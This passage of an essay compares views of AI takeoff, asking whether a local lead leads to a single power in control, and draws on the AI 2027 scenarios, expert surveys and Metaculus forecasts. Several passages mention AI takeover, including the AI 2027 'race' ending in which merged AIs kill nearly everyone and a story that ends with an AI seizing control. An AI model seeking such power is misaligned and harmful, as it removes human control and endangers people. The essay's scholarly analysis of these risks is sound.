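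A less extreme version can happen within one country. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American AI projects and have most of their chips sold to the leading one, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The government already has power over all of these companies and uses it to widen the US lead over China.

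In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey of foreign policy experts that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026. More than 60 percent of respondents thought nationalising a leading AI laboratory would concentrate the ability to build the most advanced AI in fewer hands. About 43 percent thought a binding international treaty would do the same. This surprised the organisers, who suggest that respondents may have had in mind Cold War arms control, which was meant to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

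### Where the main views and scenarios belong

Rice's page has a table comparing five views of takeoff. One column is for whether there will be a discontinuity, meaning that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. Another is for whether there will be a decisive strategic advantage or a unipolar outcome.

| View | Discontinuity? | Decisive advantage or unipolar outcome? |
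|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | No | No? |

The table mainly separates sudden leads from leads of any kind, which resembles the distinction between locality and polarity but isn't quite the same. The rest of the last column's heading is about whether a single project can get "massively ahead", by investing more or by turning a small lead into a large one, which is a question about locality. The table doesn't have a column for who ends up in control.

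Yudkowsky's entries fit what he wrote in 2008. But he allowed that a project able to take over the world might not do it. The second "yes" is therefore safer to read as a claim about a decisive advantage than about a unipolar outcome.

Christiano's second "no" is right for companies but too strong for states, since he thought a major power might come to dominate the others.

Kokotajlo's "yes" has to be read as "possibly", especially since his retraction in 2021. Rice notes that this row needs to be split because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind.

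Hanson's two entries are fair, but he also fears that countries will choose to create a world government, so his view of takeoff doesn't commit him to predicting a multipolar future. Rice is unsure how Hanson's view differs from Christiano's. Rice's notes quote Hanson as accepting that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, which makes the two views look rather similar.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that do particular jobs, including improving AI. He argues that a well-prepared world could use such services to defend itself against a superintelligence that tried to take over. This supports the "no" for a rogue AI in a prepared world, but it doesn't rule out a takeover by a government that controls most of the services, so Rice's question mark seems right.

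*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* illustrates how similar beginnings can end differently. Five of its seven stories begin with one state ahead or secretly trying to get ahead. Two of these end with that state in charge of the world, and one ends with an AI takeover. In another, the leader gives its power away. In the fifth, rivals discover the secret project and demand concessions that actually remove the leader's advantage, and the leader has to join a multinational project.

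The essay matches the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* to a story in which rivals discover the leader but fail to stop it. It matches the "race" ending, in which the American and Chinese AIs merge and later kill nearly everyone, to the AI takeover. Both endings are unipolar, with an American-dominated world government in one and a single AI in the other. They branch off from the same takeoff, so comparing them can't show whether a less local takeoff would have ended differently. It's also unclear how local that takeoff is, because China's project is only about two months behind, but by then the leading AI can do a great deal of research in two months.

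| | One power ends up in control | Several powers remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Local takeoff** | Yudkowsky's hard takeoff; Kokotajlo's 2019 argument; a secret project that wins; probably both endings of *AI 2027* | A leader that gives up its power; a leader that rivals catch and force to share |
| **Global takeoff** | Davidson's country that outgrows the world, if it then rules it | The views of Christiano, Hanson and Drexler; states that deter one another until they sign a treaty |

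None of Rice's five views belongs in the lower left-hand cell, which may be why discussions of takeoff so often overlook it, but a government or an agreement could lead to that outcome.

One of the essay's stories is hard to classify as unipolar or multipolar. The nuclear states agree to move all advanced AI development into a single data centre complex under mutual inspection, and eventually build a superintelligence that aims to satisfy all their governments. The essay counts this as multipolar because no nation can dominate the others. But if none of them could overrule or switch off the AI, they would have created a single power by agreement, and every other country would be subject to it without having had a say. Control also comes first in this story, because the agreement puts all the progress in one place.

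### What surveys and forecasts ask

No public survey seems to have asked the same people both how far ahead the leading project will be and whether one power will end up in control. Several have asked about parts of these questions.

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked respondents to rate features of advanced AI on a five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "very likely", and converted the ratings into average scores out of 100. They received 79 responses on likelihood, from a group that included both AI safety researchers and relative newcomers to the subject. A fast takeoff averaged 45. In a separate question about how widely advanced AI would spread, "multipolar" averaged 66, "decentralized" 49 and "centralized" 38. Here "multipolar" means that several large companies keep pace with one another, so the question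 is about how concentrated AI progress is rather than who ends up in control.

The three scores add up to 153, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives. Kilian and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between the spread of AI and the kind of race developers are in. But they calculated it from averages that mix opposite answers, such as "centralized" and "decentralized", so we can't learn from it which kind of spread goes with which kind of race.

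The Council on Foreign Relations came closer to asking two separate questions. Brandt and Segal report that 46 percent of its experts expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. Few chose anything near the middle. More than 80 percent leaned towards the major countries each going their own way on AI rules rather than following common, enforceable ones.

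At least 26 percent of respondents must have expected both concentrated AI and fragmented rules, because 46 and 80 add up to 26 more than 100. A good many experts therefore don't expect concentrated ability to bring unified control. Neither survey question exactly matches ours, though, because two or three actors are still more than one, and a world with common rules can have many independent powers. Most respondents lived in North America, and they came from the Council's own networks. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with only 32 percent of those 65 or older.

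Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site, covers only the outcome. The forecast stood at 33 percent with 59 forecasters. An earlier copy of the question showed 50 percent with 54 forecasters, so the forecast fell 17 points while the number of forecasters rose by only five. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy* stood at 7 percent with 32 forecasters. The gap between the two questions makes sense if forecasters expect a singleton to come from governments or AI systems, or to take longer than five years, but the questions may also just have drawn different people with different opinions.

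Even a reliable forecast of a 33 percent chance that a single power ends up in control wouldn't be enough to work out how strongly locality and polarity are linked. If a local takeoff has a 40 percent chance, the overall chance of a single power is 33 percent when 60 percent of local takeoffs and 15 percent of global ones end that way. Learning that the takeoff is local then nearly doubles the chance of a single power. The overall chance is also 33 percent when both kinds of takeoff end that way 33 percent of the time, but then learning that the takeoff is local changes nothing.
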